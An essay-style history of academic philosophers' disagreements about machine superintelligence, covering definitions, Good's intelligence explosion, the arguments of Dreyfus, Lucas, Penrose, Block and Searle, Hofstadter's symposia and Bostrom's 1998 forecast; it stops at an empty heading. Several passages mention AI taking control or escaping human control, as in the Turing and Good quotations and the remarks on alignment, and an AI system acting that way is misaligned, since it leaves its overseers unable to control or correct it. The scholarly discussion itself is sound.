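# Why academic philosophers divided over machine superintelligence, from the 1990s to 2026

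## What philosophers disagreed about

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Since the 1990s, academic philosophers have disagreed about whether machines could reach that level, when they might, what would then happen to people, and whether universities should study the question at all. Nick Bostrom, who worked for many years at Oxford, and David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher of mind, took the prospect seriously. Critics have called it confused, too remote to matter, or a distraction from the harm that computers already do. The argument began in the philosophy of mind, which studies what thoughts and experiences are, and later spread to ethics.

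### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) quotes the definition above from Bostrom's 2014 book. The definition requires a broad advantage over humans as well as a large one, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster fails because it can do nothing else. Bostrom's earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), also excluded companies and the scientific community. These accomplish things that no single person can, but they are not intellects, and one cannot hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), suggested a larger gap, with a superintelligence at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

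Human-level AI, the usual intermediate milestone, is harder to define. Chalmers meant AI at least as intelligent as an average human. When Müller and Bostrom polled experts in 2012 and 2013, they avoided the phrase because they thought it was elusive and likely to put respondents off. They asked instead about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert still replied that they could not say what a typical human is. A machine might meet one of these standards years before another, so forecasts that use different standards are not strictly comparable.

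The idea that machines would go straight past the human level predates the dispute. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) lists the passage among the earliest of its kind. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Suppose somebody builds a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine can design a better machine than people can, that machine can design an even better one, and human intelligence falls far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".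 Chalmers calls it a "singularity", although other writers use that word loosely for any runaway technological change.

Good's explosion requires an assumption that the definition alone does not guarantee: each machine can improve on itself by about as much as its predecessor did. If every generation is 10 per cent more able than the last, ability grows nearly elevenfold in twenty-five generations and keeps growing. Chalmers also considers shrinking returns, where a gain of 10 per cent leads to only 5 per cent at the next generation and 2.5 per cent at the one after. Even if that series continued forever, the total gain would be about 21 per cent, too little for an explosion. Good's argument does not establish which pattern would hold.

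Good was hopeful as well as worried. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and Good described it as the last invention that people need ever make. Chalmers's quotation stops there, but the fuller one in Bostrom's book, which Bookmate excerpts, includes the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In a 1959 lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good had said more bluntly that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

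That last remark anticipates alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, or what is good. The field is now large, and its researchers define alignment in different ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, defines it in terms of intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that current work mostly concerns behaviour. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one conception on which an aligned system only has to reliably do the tasks people give it. An engineer can work on that without having an opinion about superintelligence. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 alignment papers, attributes a larger ambition to the field, based on a "contested belief" that aligning systems with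 human values can avert catastrophes in which AI escapes human control. Philosophical doubts about superintelligence matter far more to this ambition than to the everyday work of making systems reliable.

### Four claims

Someone who says that philosophers should take superintelligence seriously may mean that it is possible, that it may arrive in the foreseeable future, that it would be dangerous, or that academics should study it now. A good objection to one of these claims can be mistaken for an objection to all four.

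Other writers have divided the subject differently. Müller and Bostrom name two main questions, when superintelligence might come and what its impact would be. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Michael Bess (2020) lists six "nested questions", from whether anyone can build such a machine to how people would live among several of them. Most of Bess's questions arise only if an earlier one is answered a certain way. The claim that superintelligence is worth studying doesn't depend on earlier answers in this way, since a person can think a question worth researching without knowing the answer.

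Five invented philosophers illustrate the disagreements. Ruth thinks the brain is a biological machine that engineers will surpass, perhaps in a thousand years, and sees no reason for a university to hire anybody to think about it today. Tom puts the chance of superintelligence this century at 2 per cent, thinks it would probably go badly, and wants research now, as he would for an asteroid with the same odds. Ingrid expects superintelligence within decades but does not fear it, because she thinks any sufficiently rational being will come to see what is morally right. Paul shares Tom's fears and expects the machines sooner, but doubts that philosophers can say anything useful until engineers know what the machines will be like. Joan denies that a computer will ever understand a sentence, but she accepts all four claims because a machine that understood nothing might still outperform people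 at everything.

Tom's reasoning is close to that of Chalmers, who wrote that even a small chance of a singularity would make it worth thinking about what form it might take and whether anyone could influence the outcome. High stakes can justify studying an unlikely event, but not if the research would change nothing, which is Paul's worry. The case for studying the subject now therefore depends as much on whether early work would help as on when superintelligence might arrive.

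Even people who took machine superintelligence seriously predicted widely different dates. According to Chalmers, Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Bostrom argued in 1998 that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. In 2010, Chalmers considered the lower bar of human-level AI. He said he would be surprised to see it within three decades but gave it a better than even chance before 2100.

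### Behaviour, meaning and experience

Joan's position makes sense only if behaving intelligently is different from having a mind. Philosophers of mind had been arguing about whether the two differ for decades before Bostrom or Chalmers wrote on superintelligence.

Many of them were functionalists, who hold that what makes something a mental state of a given kind is its causal role, whatever material plays that role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately crude account of pain as an example. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of the state, and wincing or moaning. In humans, some kind of nerve activity may play this role. On this account, a Martian or an android would also be in pain if its silicon parts played the same role.

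Functionalism is easy to confuse with behaviourism, the older view that talk about the mind is really talk about dispositions to behave. Behaviourists struggle to explain how a skilled actor can wince without pain, or how a determined patient can be in agony and keep still. Functionalists can explain such cases because they define pain partly by its connections to other inner states, such as the patient's wish not to show it.

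Functionalists have no objection in principle to a mind made of silicon, but their view leaves open whether anyone can work out the right functional organisation and build it. Someone who rejects functionalism may think that a machine could match all outward human behaviour and still have no mental life.

One thing it might lack is intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of a person thinking about a piano, where something in the thought picks out a piano. The word has little to do with intentions in the everyday sense, since beliefs, hopes and regrets all have intentionality. Franz Brentano, who introduced the idea into modern philosophy in the 1870s, held that all mental states have it and that nothing else does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* credits this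 thesis with shaping much of the philosophy of mind in the twentieth century.

When a weather program prints "rain", the word is about rain to the person who reads it. The same is true of a printed almanac, which nobody thinks has beliefs about the weather. Philosophers disagree about whether anything inside the computer is about rain, apart from what its users read into it. A functionalist can say yes, provided that the machine's states are connected to rain, and to each other, in the way that a person's beliefs are. John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, is the most famous attempt to show that running a program is never enough to make a machine's states about anything.

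Consciousness is subjective experience, such as the taste of coffee or the pain of a burn, and a system might in principle behave intelligently without it. Bostrom's 1998 definition leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. Chalmers thinks the right kind of machine would be, but set the issue aside by defining intelligence, for the argument's purposes, by behaviour alone, meaning the physical outputs a system produces. Chalmers argued that machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent. The Singapore agenda of 2026 similarly defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals.

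This behavioural definition seems fair for a question about effects. It also weakens many objections. Even if machines cannot understand, they might still outperform people, unless the performance requires understanding. Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, held that no computational machine could emulate human cognition. That objection concerns what machines can do, so it still applies under this definition, while Searle's may not.

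Questions about minds still matter to the debate. Arguments that superintelligence would be dangerous usually refer to the machine's goals, and a critic may reply that only a thing with intentionality can have goals. The usual answer is that a chess program can checkmate its opponent without having desires. Consciousness matters because people may owe something to a machine that can suffer, and because, if unfeeling machines replaced humanity, there might be nobody left for whom anything went well or badly.

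These questions belong to ethics, and so does Ingrid's belief that intelligence brings goodness with it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, contradicts her. By 2025 the subject was an established part of surveys of the field. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has a section on the singularity that covers the orthogonality thesis and existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The section also raises the question of whether the whole concern is just a narrative about fictional AI.

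### How a topic gains standing

Chalmers thought that the intelligence explosion ought to interest philosophers, but observed in 2010 that it interested only a few of them. Most of the discussion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops of the Singularity Institute, an independent organisation. Chalmers suggested that the idea's speculative flavour may have put academics off. The way academic philosophy distributes jobs and recognition may also have mattered.

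A philosopher's career depends on publishing in respected journals, getting a permanent post, attracting doctoral students and grants, and impressing the senior people who referee papers and write references. In *Why Do Philosophy PhD Programs Even Exist?* (2025), a dialogue on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, one speaker describes the ideal doctoral graduate as someone who publishes in the highest-ranked journal possible and gains a reputation in a small niche. A new topic has no niche yet, and a student who chooses it needs a supervisor who can judge the work, referees who think it counts as philosophy, and a hiring committee that agrees with the referees.

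Hiring figures show that a few departments have a large influence on this. In *Prestige Bias*, De Cruz (2018) examined 1,254 junior appointments from 2012 to 2017. The twenty top-ranked departments made 97 of them, hiring 88 people with doctorates from the same twenty departments and one from an unranked department. Graduates of the top twenty also took 37 per cent of all the jobs in the data. De Cruz grants that these figures alone cannot show whether prestige or ability explains the pattern. Either way, a new subject that nobody teaches in those departments will have few advocates among the next generation of professors. Reputation can also affect funding. De Cruz cites an analysis of Britain's research assessment which suggested that newer universities may receive up to two thirds less research funding than they would under blind review.

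Some of this influence is informal. Petrovich (2021) used the acknowledgments in 2,073 articles from five prestigious journals to map who helps whom in analytic philosophy and how recognition is spread among analytic philosophers. Analytic philosophy is the dominant style in English-speaking departments.

The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross have a general theory of how intellectual movements succeed. *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser 2014) summarises the theory as saying that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status figures are unhappy with the state of their field. It does better if it has access to funding and jobs, places to meet recruits, and a way of putting its ideas that suits the concerns of people already in the field. Muehlhauser had a practical interest in the subject as head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the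 Singularity Institute. Frickel told him that new ideas are necessary but not sufficient, and that they succeed when people champion them and organise support. The theory rests on case studies, which Frickel admitted do not generalise well, so it is better used as a list of things to look for than as a law.

The most prestigious general philosophy journals accept papers on any subject in principle, but De Cruz found that they concentrate on language, knowledge, metaphysics and mind. In the 1990s it was therefore obvious where to publish a paper on whether a computer could think, but not one on when computers would overtake people. Bostrom's paper on the latter appeared in the *International Journal of Futures Studies*.

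## The 1990s: arguments against machine minds

Philosophers who wrote about computers in the 1990s were mostly still arguing over older work. J. R. Lucas had published an argument from mathematical logic in 1961, Hubert Dreyfus a book attacking AI research in 1972, John Searle the Chinese room argument in 1980, and Ned Block a case against behavioural tests of intelligence in 1981. None of these works was mainly about superintelligence, and their arguments differ a good deal in how strongly they would count against it.

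### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus came to the subject while teaching theories of knowledge and perception at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), when his students told him that computers had made such theories obsolete. They said the laboratory of his colleague Marvin Minsky was on the way to building a machine that could know and perceive on its own. Dreyfus discussed this with his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, and RAND hired Dreyfus as a consultant to evaluate its AI programme. His critical paper followed in December 1965. Seymour Papert of MIT drafted a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, and began it by complaining that Dreyfus had revived an "old game of generating curious arguments".

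Dreyfus's target was symbolic AI, in which programmers give a machine facts in the form of symbols, together with rules for combining them. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992) reissued his book twenty years after its first edition, with a new introduction that treats this approach as a thing of the past. Symbolic AI had worked well in small artificial settings. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, for instance, could respond to English-like commands by moving simulated blocks. But when researchers tried to write programs that understood children's stories, they found that the programs lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. Minsky, who had once announced that the problem of AI would be substantially solved within a generation, was by 1982 calling it one of the hardest that science had ever undertaken.

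Dreyfus's explanation starts with the common sense needed to understand even a simple story. Dreyfus, who had studied the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, held that common sense is mostly skill, whereas the symbolic researchers assumed it was a huge stock of facts that somebody only had to write down. For example, in a society where people exchange gifts, immediately returning an identical object gives offence. People who grew up there know what to give back, and when, without consulting a list.

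Dreyfus used his brother's account of how people learn to argue that skills are not rules that people follow unconsciously. A beginner at chess follows rules about controlling the centre or counting pieces. With more experience, the player notices things that depend on the whole position, such as a weakness on the king's side, and later sees which of them matter. A grandmaster usually sees the right move almost at once. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum thought that people who learned to tie their shoelaces by a rule must still be following it without knowing. Dreyfus replied that this was like saying that cyclists who learned with training wheels are now using invisible ones.

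Even if somebody wrote all the facts down, the machine would still have to find the ones that matter at a given moment, and Dreyfus thought this at least as hard. He imagined a baseball manager, with a computer full of statistics, who sends in a substitute batter. The substitute hits a home run, but the team's owner complains that his batting average is lower than that of the man he replaced. The manager answers that the substitute's average is higher in day games like this one. The owner replies that it is lower against left-handed pitchers like the one he faced. More statistics won't settle this, because the two men disagree about which statistics apply. To know which apply, one has to know what sort of situation it is, but that requires already knowing which of its features matter. People somehow manage despite this circularity. They also find relevant facts more easily as they learn more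 about a subject, while a program that searches a database slows down as the database grows.

Douglas Lenat was more optimistic than Dreyfus. His team was partway through Cyc, a ten-year project to write down the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out, such as the fact that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is there too. Lenat put the chance of success at 60 per cent and acknowledged the difficulties. One of his examples was "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Most readers take "it" to be the dog, but if the second sentence is "She smashed it" or "She pressed her nose up against it," then "it" is the window. Lenat hoped that a program with enough facts about perception, emotion and movement could work this out. Dreyfus thought that readers do it by imagining themselves in front of the window, which requires feelings and a body.

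Critics objected that Dreyfus had only described how expertise feels, and that rules might still be producing it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of symbolic AI, argued that nobody had offered a specific alternative. By 1992 neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between simple units, provided one. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe two factions among the computer pioneers of the early 1950s, one that wanted to manipulate symbols and one that wanted to model the brain, and by the late 1980s brain modelling was popular again. A network called NETtalk learned to read English text aloud clearly enough for a native speaker to understand it easily. Researchers who trained it from several starting points found no consistent higher-order features, which Dreyfus took as evidence that a skill does not require a theory of its subject.

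Dreyfus did not expect neural networks to get much further. A network has to generalise from its examples, and which generalisations are sensible depends on what people care about. He told a story, possibly apocryphal, about an army project to train a network to spot tanks in a forest. The network did very well, but somebody later noticed that all the photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and all those without on a cloudy one, so it had learned to detect shadows instead. Dreyfus concluded that the approach was "merely getting its deserved chance to fail". He saw more promise in reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error. A backgammon program had already reached the standard of a good tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself.

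The forecast about neural networks was wrong, since today's most capable AI systems are neural networks. The criticism of symbolic AI held up much better, and some of the field's researchers came to respect it. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* devoted part of a 1996 issue to *What Computers Still Can't Do: Five Reviews and a Response*. One reviewer, Collins (1996), accepted the book's arguments and predictions in *Embedded or embodied?* but alleged three faults in the book.

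In 1992 Dreyfus said that the failure of symbolic AI did not prove it impossible, a more careful position than the blanket denial Chalmers attributes to him. Chalmers replies that the objections apply to rule-following systems, and that engineers might build a mind another way, perhaps from brain-like networks. So Dreyfus's argument, if sound, counts against the claim that superintelligence may arrive in the foreseeable future, but only until someone has a better method. It does not affect the claims that superintelligence is possible or that it would be dangerous. Dreyfus had little patience with forecasts, and two decades later he refused to answer a questionnaire on the subject.

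### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Lucas tried to prove something much stronger, using a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules precise enough for a machine to apply. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to the statement that the system cannot prove G. If the system could prove G, it could also prove that it had done so. That would contradict G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, which means that G is true.

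Lucas argued that a computer doing mathematics is equivalent to some formal system, so there is a sentence it cannot prove but that a human mathematician can see to be true by following Gödel's reasoning. Adding that sentence as an axiom does not help, because the enlarged system has another unprovable sentence. Lucas concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the human mind.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He argued that mathematicians cannot be relying on any procedure they could know to be sound. From this he inferred that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate, and he looked for them in quantum physics.

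The standard reply is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the system is consistent, then G is true. An ordinary system of arithmetic can prove the same conditional. To assert G itself, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent, and nobody could check this for a program as complicated as a human brain. Mathematicians are also unreliable judges of consistency. Gottlob Frege thought the axioms he published in 1893 were sound until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

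The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a different answer in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), using chess as an analogy. No practical procedure is guaranteed to win at chess, yet computers play it superbly with methods that sometimes fail. A computer might also do mathematics using rules of thumb that occasionally lead to mistakes. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, but it doesn't prevent such a program from finding as many truths as a person, who also makes mistakes.

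If the argument were sound, it would come closer than Dreyfus's to refuting the possibility of superintelligence, but only in ordinary computers. Penrose thought the brain was a physical mechanism, so, as Chalmers points out, engineers might build a device that exploits the same quantum processes. Lucas did not rule out an artificial mind either. He allowed that people might one day build something complicated enough to have a mind of its own, but said it would no longer be a machine in his sense, a distinction that does little to address worries about being outwitted by it.

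### Block's conversation machine

Both of these arguments concern what machines can do, whereas Block's concerns what their success would prove. In 1950 Turing had proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a machine could pass for a person in typed conversation. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Block described a machine that would pass this test without any intelligence.

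The number of conversations that two people can type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagined programmers writing out and storing every one in which the machine's side makes sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. After each further sentence from the judge, it finds a conversation that matches the exchange so far, until the hour is up. Its replies are as good as the programmers could make them, but it only looks them up. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of processing that produces it.

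Nobody could build this machine. If the judge has a thousand reasonable things to say at each turn and takes thirty turns, there are 10<sup>90</sup> possible sequences of the judge's remarks, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block knew that the machine was impractical, and replied that this does not matter to a point about what the word "intelligent" means. But it matters to anyone who wants to know what real machines will be like, because a machine that can be built has to produce good answers by some cleverer method. Its good conversation is then some evidence that it has such a method.

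Chalmers uses a behavioural definition, under which Block's argument would refute none of the four claims about superintelligence, although Block could fairly object that the definition is not one of intelligence. Block's machine also gives little reason to doubt that an emulated brain would be intelligent, because the machine shares only its typed output with a person, whereas an emulation copies the brain's internal processes in some detail.

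### Searle and the Chinese room

Searle's thought experiment also concerns a system that talks without understanding, but this one runs an ordinary program. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the book's rules, which tell him which characters to pass out based on the shapes of those he receives. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He has everything that a computer gets from a program, so Searle concludes that no computer could understand Chinese just by running one.

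In *Scientific American* in 1990, John Searle set out his argument that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. It has three premises. The first is that programs are formal, meaning that they specify operations on symbols by their shape alone. The second is that minds have contents, since thoughts are about things. The third is that operations on symbols are not by themselves enough to produce contents. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Searle's Chinese room thought experiment is meant to support.

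The best-known reply, called the systems reply, is that Searle, as the man in the room, is only one part of the system, like a computer's central processor, and that the whole arrangement of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle mocked the idea that a room might understand Chinese. In a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett said that Searle had misread the reply. He said it relies on a distinction between levels that is neither mysterious nor new, since a whole can have properties that its parts lack. Searle answered by imagining that the man memorises the rules and does everything in his head. The man would then contain the whole system, Searle argued, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say that one skull would then hold two sets of mental states and that the man would have access to only one of them, though by this point both sides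 are relying mostly on intuition.

Searle held that brains cause consciousness, and that anything else that causes it must have the same causal powers. He did not rule out an artificial device with those powers, but people often took him to mean that only flesh can think. He complained about this misreading in a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, after a reviewer of Penrose had attributed to him the view that computers cannot be conscious because they are made of transistors.

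### "I Married a Computer"

In 1999 Searle applied the argument to *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a new book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil forecast that computers would soon greatly exceed human intelligence and that people would transfer their minds to better hardware within decades. In his review, "I Married a Computer", published in The New York Review of Books, Searle assumed for the sake of argument that computers could and would do everything Kurzweil said, but he declared these successes irrelevant to "the issues that really concern us about human consciousness and cognition".

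Searle's main example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It could examine 200 million positions a second and, according to press reports, typically looked twelve moves ahead, counting both players' moves. It scored the resulting positions on what IBM said were about 8,000 factors, then worked back to the current position and chose the move that led to the highest score. Searle compared this to a man who cannot play chess but wins games by looking up meaningless symbols in a book. He wrote that Kasparov was playing chess and that nothing remotely like that happened inside the machine.

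Searle accused Kurzweil of two confusions. The first was between simulating a process and duplicating it. Searle argued that nobody expects a perfect computer simulation of the stomach to digest a pizza, and that there is no more reason to expect a simulated brain to be conscious. The second concerned the word "intelligence". In the psychological sense, Searle is more intelligent than his dog, and a pocket calculator has no intelligence at all. In a looser sense, a calculator is more intelligent than any mathematician, because people use it to get better answers. Searle thought Kurzweil shifted from the looser sense to the psychological one.

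Kurzweil responded in the following month's New York Review of Books. He gave a version of the systems reply, writing that he understands English even though none of his neurons do. He denied that he was talking about mere simulation, and said engineers would learn from the brain how to build functional equivalents of it, just as they could build an artificial stomach that really digested pizza. He also challenged the thought experiment itself, arguing that a competent questioner would soon expose a machine with no understanding of language.

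Searle answered that "functionally equivalent" was ambiguous, because a calculator is equivalent to a person in producing sums but not in producing the conscious thoughts that go with them. He added that if the man in the room has no way to get from the symbols to their meanings, neither does the whole computer. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, called the Chinese room "hoary" and thought the dispute showed a chasm between traditional philosophers' intuitions and the new sciences of mind.

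Kurzweil's point about the competent questioner could have become part of a serious objection to superintelligent computers. If convincing conversation requires understanding, and programs can never understand, then programs will never hold a convincing conversation. But Kurzweil accepted only the first premise and Searle only the second, so neither drew this conclusion.

Searle's argument therefore does not refute any of the four claims, including the claim that superintelligence would be dangerous, though he later argued against that claim in a review of Bostrom's book. In 1999 he thought that a machine's victories did not matter much to people, and that Deep Blue was no more significant for human chess than a steel robot that nobody could tackle would be for human football. The comparison works because leagues can refuse to let the robot play, but a company cannot stop a competitor from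 using a better machine to design its products, whether or not the machine understands anything.

### Why the defenders had other concerns

Even among philosophers who thought that machines could have minds, few asked what very capable machines would do, the question that Searle had set aside. They seldom discussed this omission, so their reasons have to be inferred from what they did write about.

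Dennett was one of the best-known defenders of machine minds. In the 1990s he joined a team at MIT that was trying to build Cog, a humanoid robot that would learn about the world partly by handling things. In "The Practical Requirements for Making a Conscious Robot" (1994), he said that philosophers had spent too long debating what was possible in principle, with too few facts. But he thought it unlikely that anyone would ever make a robot conscious in just the way that people are. The obstacle might be cost. He wrote that nobody would ever assemble a gall bladder atom by atom, although it is only a collection of atoms. A philosopher who expects even a humanlike robot to be too expensive has little reason to worry about one that surpasses people at everything. In a 1997 essay on HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Dennett asked whether it could be morally responsible for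 the killings.

Paul and Patricia Churchland were interested in machines because they wanted philosophers to learn from neuroscience and valued neural networks as models of how brains work. Their article "Could a Machine Think?" appeared beside Searle's in *Scientific American* in 1990. They agreed with Searle that symbolic AI was unlikely to produce a thinking machine, but they rejected his Chinese room argument as proof that it could not. They compared it to arguing that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves because waving a magnet in a dark room doesn't light the room. The theory of light is correct, but the magnet moves far too slowly to produce visible light. Similarly, the Chinese room might be misleading about what symbols can do on a much larger scale. The Churchlands thought that a machine organised like a brain might well think, and that research would have to determine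 whether it could.

Philosophers defending functionalism against Searle only had to show that a machine could have a mind. They did not have to predict when such a machine would be built or argue that it would be more intelligent than a person. Chalmers, for example, had been interested in the intelligence explosion since he was a student, but in the mid-1990s he published a reply to Penrose and a general defence of machine minds. His paper on the intelligence explosion did not appear until 2010.

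AI researchers' record of broken promises probably added to philosophers' doubts. Simon had told a newspaper in 1973 that some researchers saw no reason why machines could not become more intelligent than people, and a hostile letter in The New York Review of Books quoted the remark as a boast. By 1991 even Lenat thought that most AI research was stalled, and Dreyfus could write that nobody in the field still expected a machine like HAL by 2001. A philosopher who predicted superintelligence would have gone well beyond what most of the engineers expected.

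### Hofstadter's symposia

Douglas Hofstadter, the Indiana University cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, did take up the question. He had long argued that machines could have minds, and had edited an anthology on the subject with Dennett in 1981. In 1997 he held a series of symposia at Stanford on creativity and computers. The largest, according to Stanford University, was about musical composition and centred partly on EMI, a program that imitates composers' styles. In 1999 Kurzweil and Moravec each published a book predicting that machines would overtake people within the coming century. Hofstadter organised symposia on that prospect at Indiana the same year and at Stanford on 1 April 2000.

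The Stanford event was titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" The announcement, which the computer pioneer Doug Engelbart (2000) forwarded in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, calls the two books' scenarios surrealistic but says the books "are not the works of crackpots". Kurzweil and Moravec spoke. The other invited speakers were the computer scientists Bill Joy, John Holland, Ralph Merkle and John Koza, the magazine editor Kevin Kelly, and the astronomer Frank Drake. Stanford's philosophy department was one of the sponsors, but no philosopher was on the list, even though Dreyfus and Searle both taught at Berkeley, about forty miles away. Mike Linksvayer (2000) pointed out on a mailing list afterwards that Hofstadter had also not invited anyone who believed that intelligence requires a biological brain.

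According to the transcript *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, Moravec estimated that the computers then available for robots were roughly equal to a guppy's brain. He predicted robot vacuum cleaners before 2010, then general-purpose robots with the abilities of a lizard, then robots that could learn like a mouse, and after thirty or forty years machines that could reason. The Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* called the symposium the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years. The institute, which promoted nanotechnology, was hardly neutral, since Merkle was one of its own people.

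In an essay that Chalmers cites, Hofstadter questioned whether anyone could forecast machine intelligence by projecting the growth of computer hardware, and he was sceptical of estimates in decades generally. But he did not think bad forecasts were a reason to ignore the subject. *Is the singularity near?* (2006), a blogger's report on a Stanford conference that year where he and Kurzweil both spoke, says Hofstadter's best point was the need for much more rigorous discussion. *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, another blogger's note on his response to Kurzweil, describes him as concerned that mainstream scientists were neither taking the central ideas seriously nor finding serious arguments against them. His doubts about timing lasted until language models improved. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* records his change of view in a 2023 interview.

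## 1998 to 2009: early work on superintelligence outside the philosophy departments

In October 1997 Nick Bostrom, then a graduate student in philosophy at the London School of Economics, asked for comments on a paper he was writing about superintelligence. He posted the request to the internet mailing list of the Extropy Institute, a group of technological optimists. In the message, *Genius dogs* (1997), he imagined training twenty poodles to carry out the elementary steps of a computer program by pressing a paw in response to coloured lights. He would then copy their brains into a very fast computer and have them run a program for general intelligence. A majority vote would overrule any dog that got bored and made a mistake. Bostrom expected the simulated dogs to perform "amazing feats of genius".

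The poodles understand the result no better than the man in Searle's Chinese room understands his Chinese answers. Bostrom was interested in what such a system could do and planned to discuss whether people could predict or control it.

### A forecast from the brain's computing power

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom made two estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain. He based the higher one on the signals passing between neurons. A brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, or connections to other neurons. Each synapse carries about 100 signals a second, and each signal contains about 5 bits of information. Multiplying these gives 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>, which Bostrom rounded to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second.

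Hans Moravec based the lower estimate on the retina, the layer of the eye that detects edges and movement. Computer-vision programs need about a billion instructions a second to do the same job, according to *Power and Presence* (Moravec 1998). The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching it should take about 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second. This is a thousandth of the other estimate because many neurons duplicate each other's work, and an efficient program could replace a group of them with something simpler.

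At the end of 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second, about six doublings short of the lower estimate of the human brain's processing power and sixteen short of the higher one. Assuming that speeds doubled every twelve to eighteen months, Bostrom calculated that the fastest machines would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. He added that AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years to use such machines.

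For the software, Bostrom suggested copying the brain's methods of learning rather than typing in knowledge as Lenat's team was doing for Cyc. This would be much easier if the brain starts life with little built-in structure, and he cited some evidence that this is true of the cortex. In one experiment on newborn ferrets, researchers replaced the normal input to the hearing region with signals from the eyes, and the region became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough to make this approach possible by about 2012. He expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI, because faster chips would make the machines think faster and one machine could copy skills that another had learned.

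Bostrom's hardware forecast did well. In a 2005 postscript he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L, at 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, had passed the lower estimate, but that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. This fits Chalmers's 2010 view that software was the main bottleneck and that hardware trends were a poor guide. Bostrom thought that backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons, but engineers now use it to train vastly larger networks.

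He was less confident than the paper's abstract suggests. In a 2008 postscript, he said he had outlined the case for superintelligence by 2033 without denying that there was also a case against it, and he put the probability below 50 per cent.

### Transhumanists and their mailing lists

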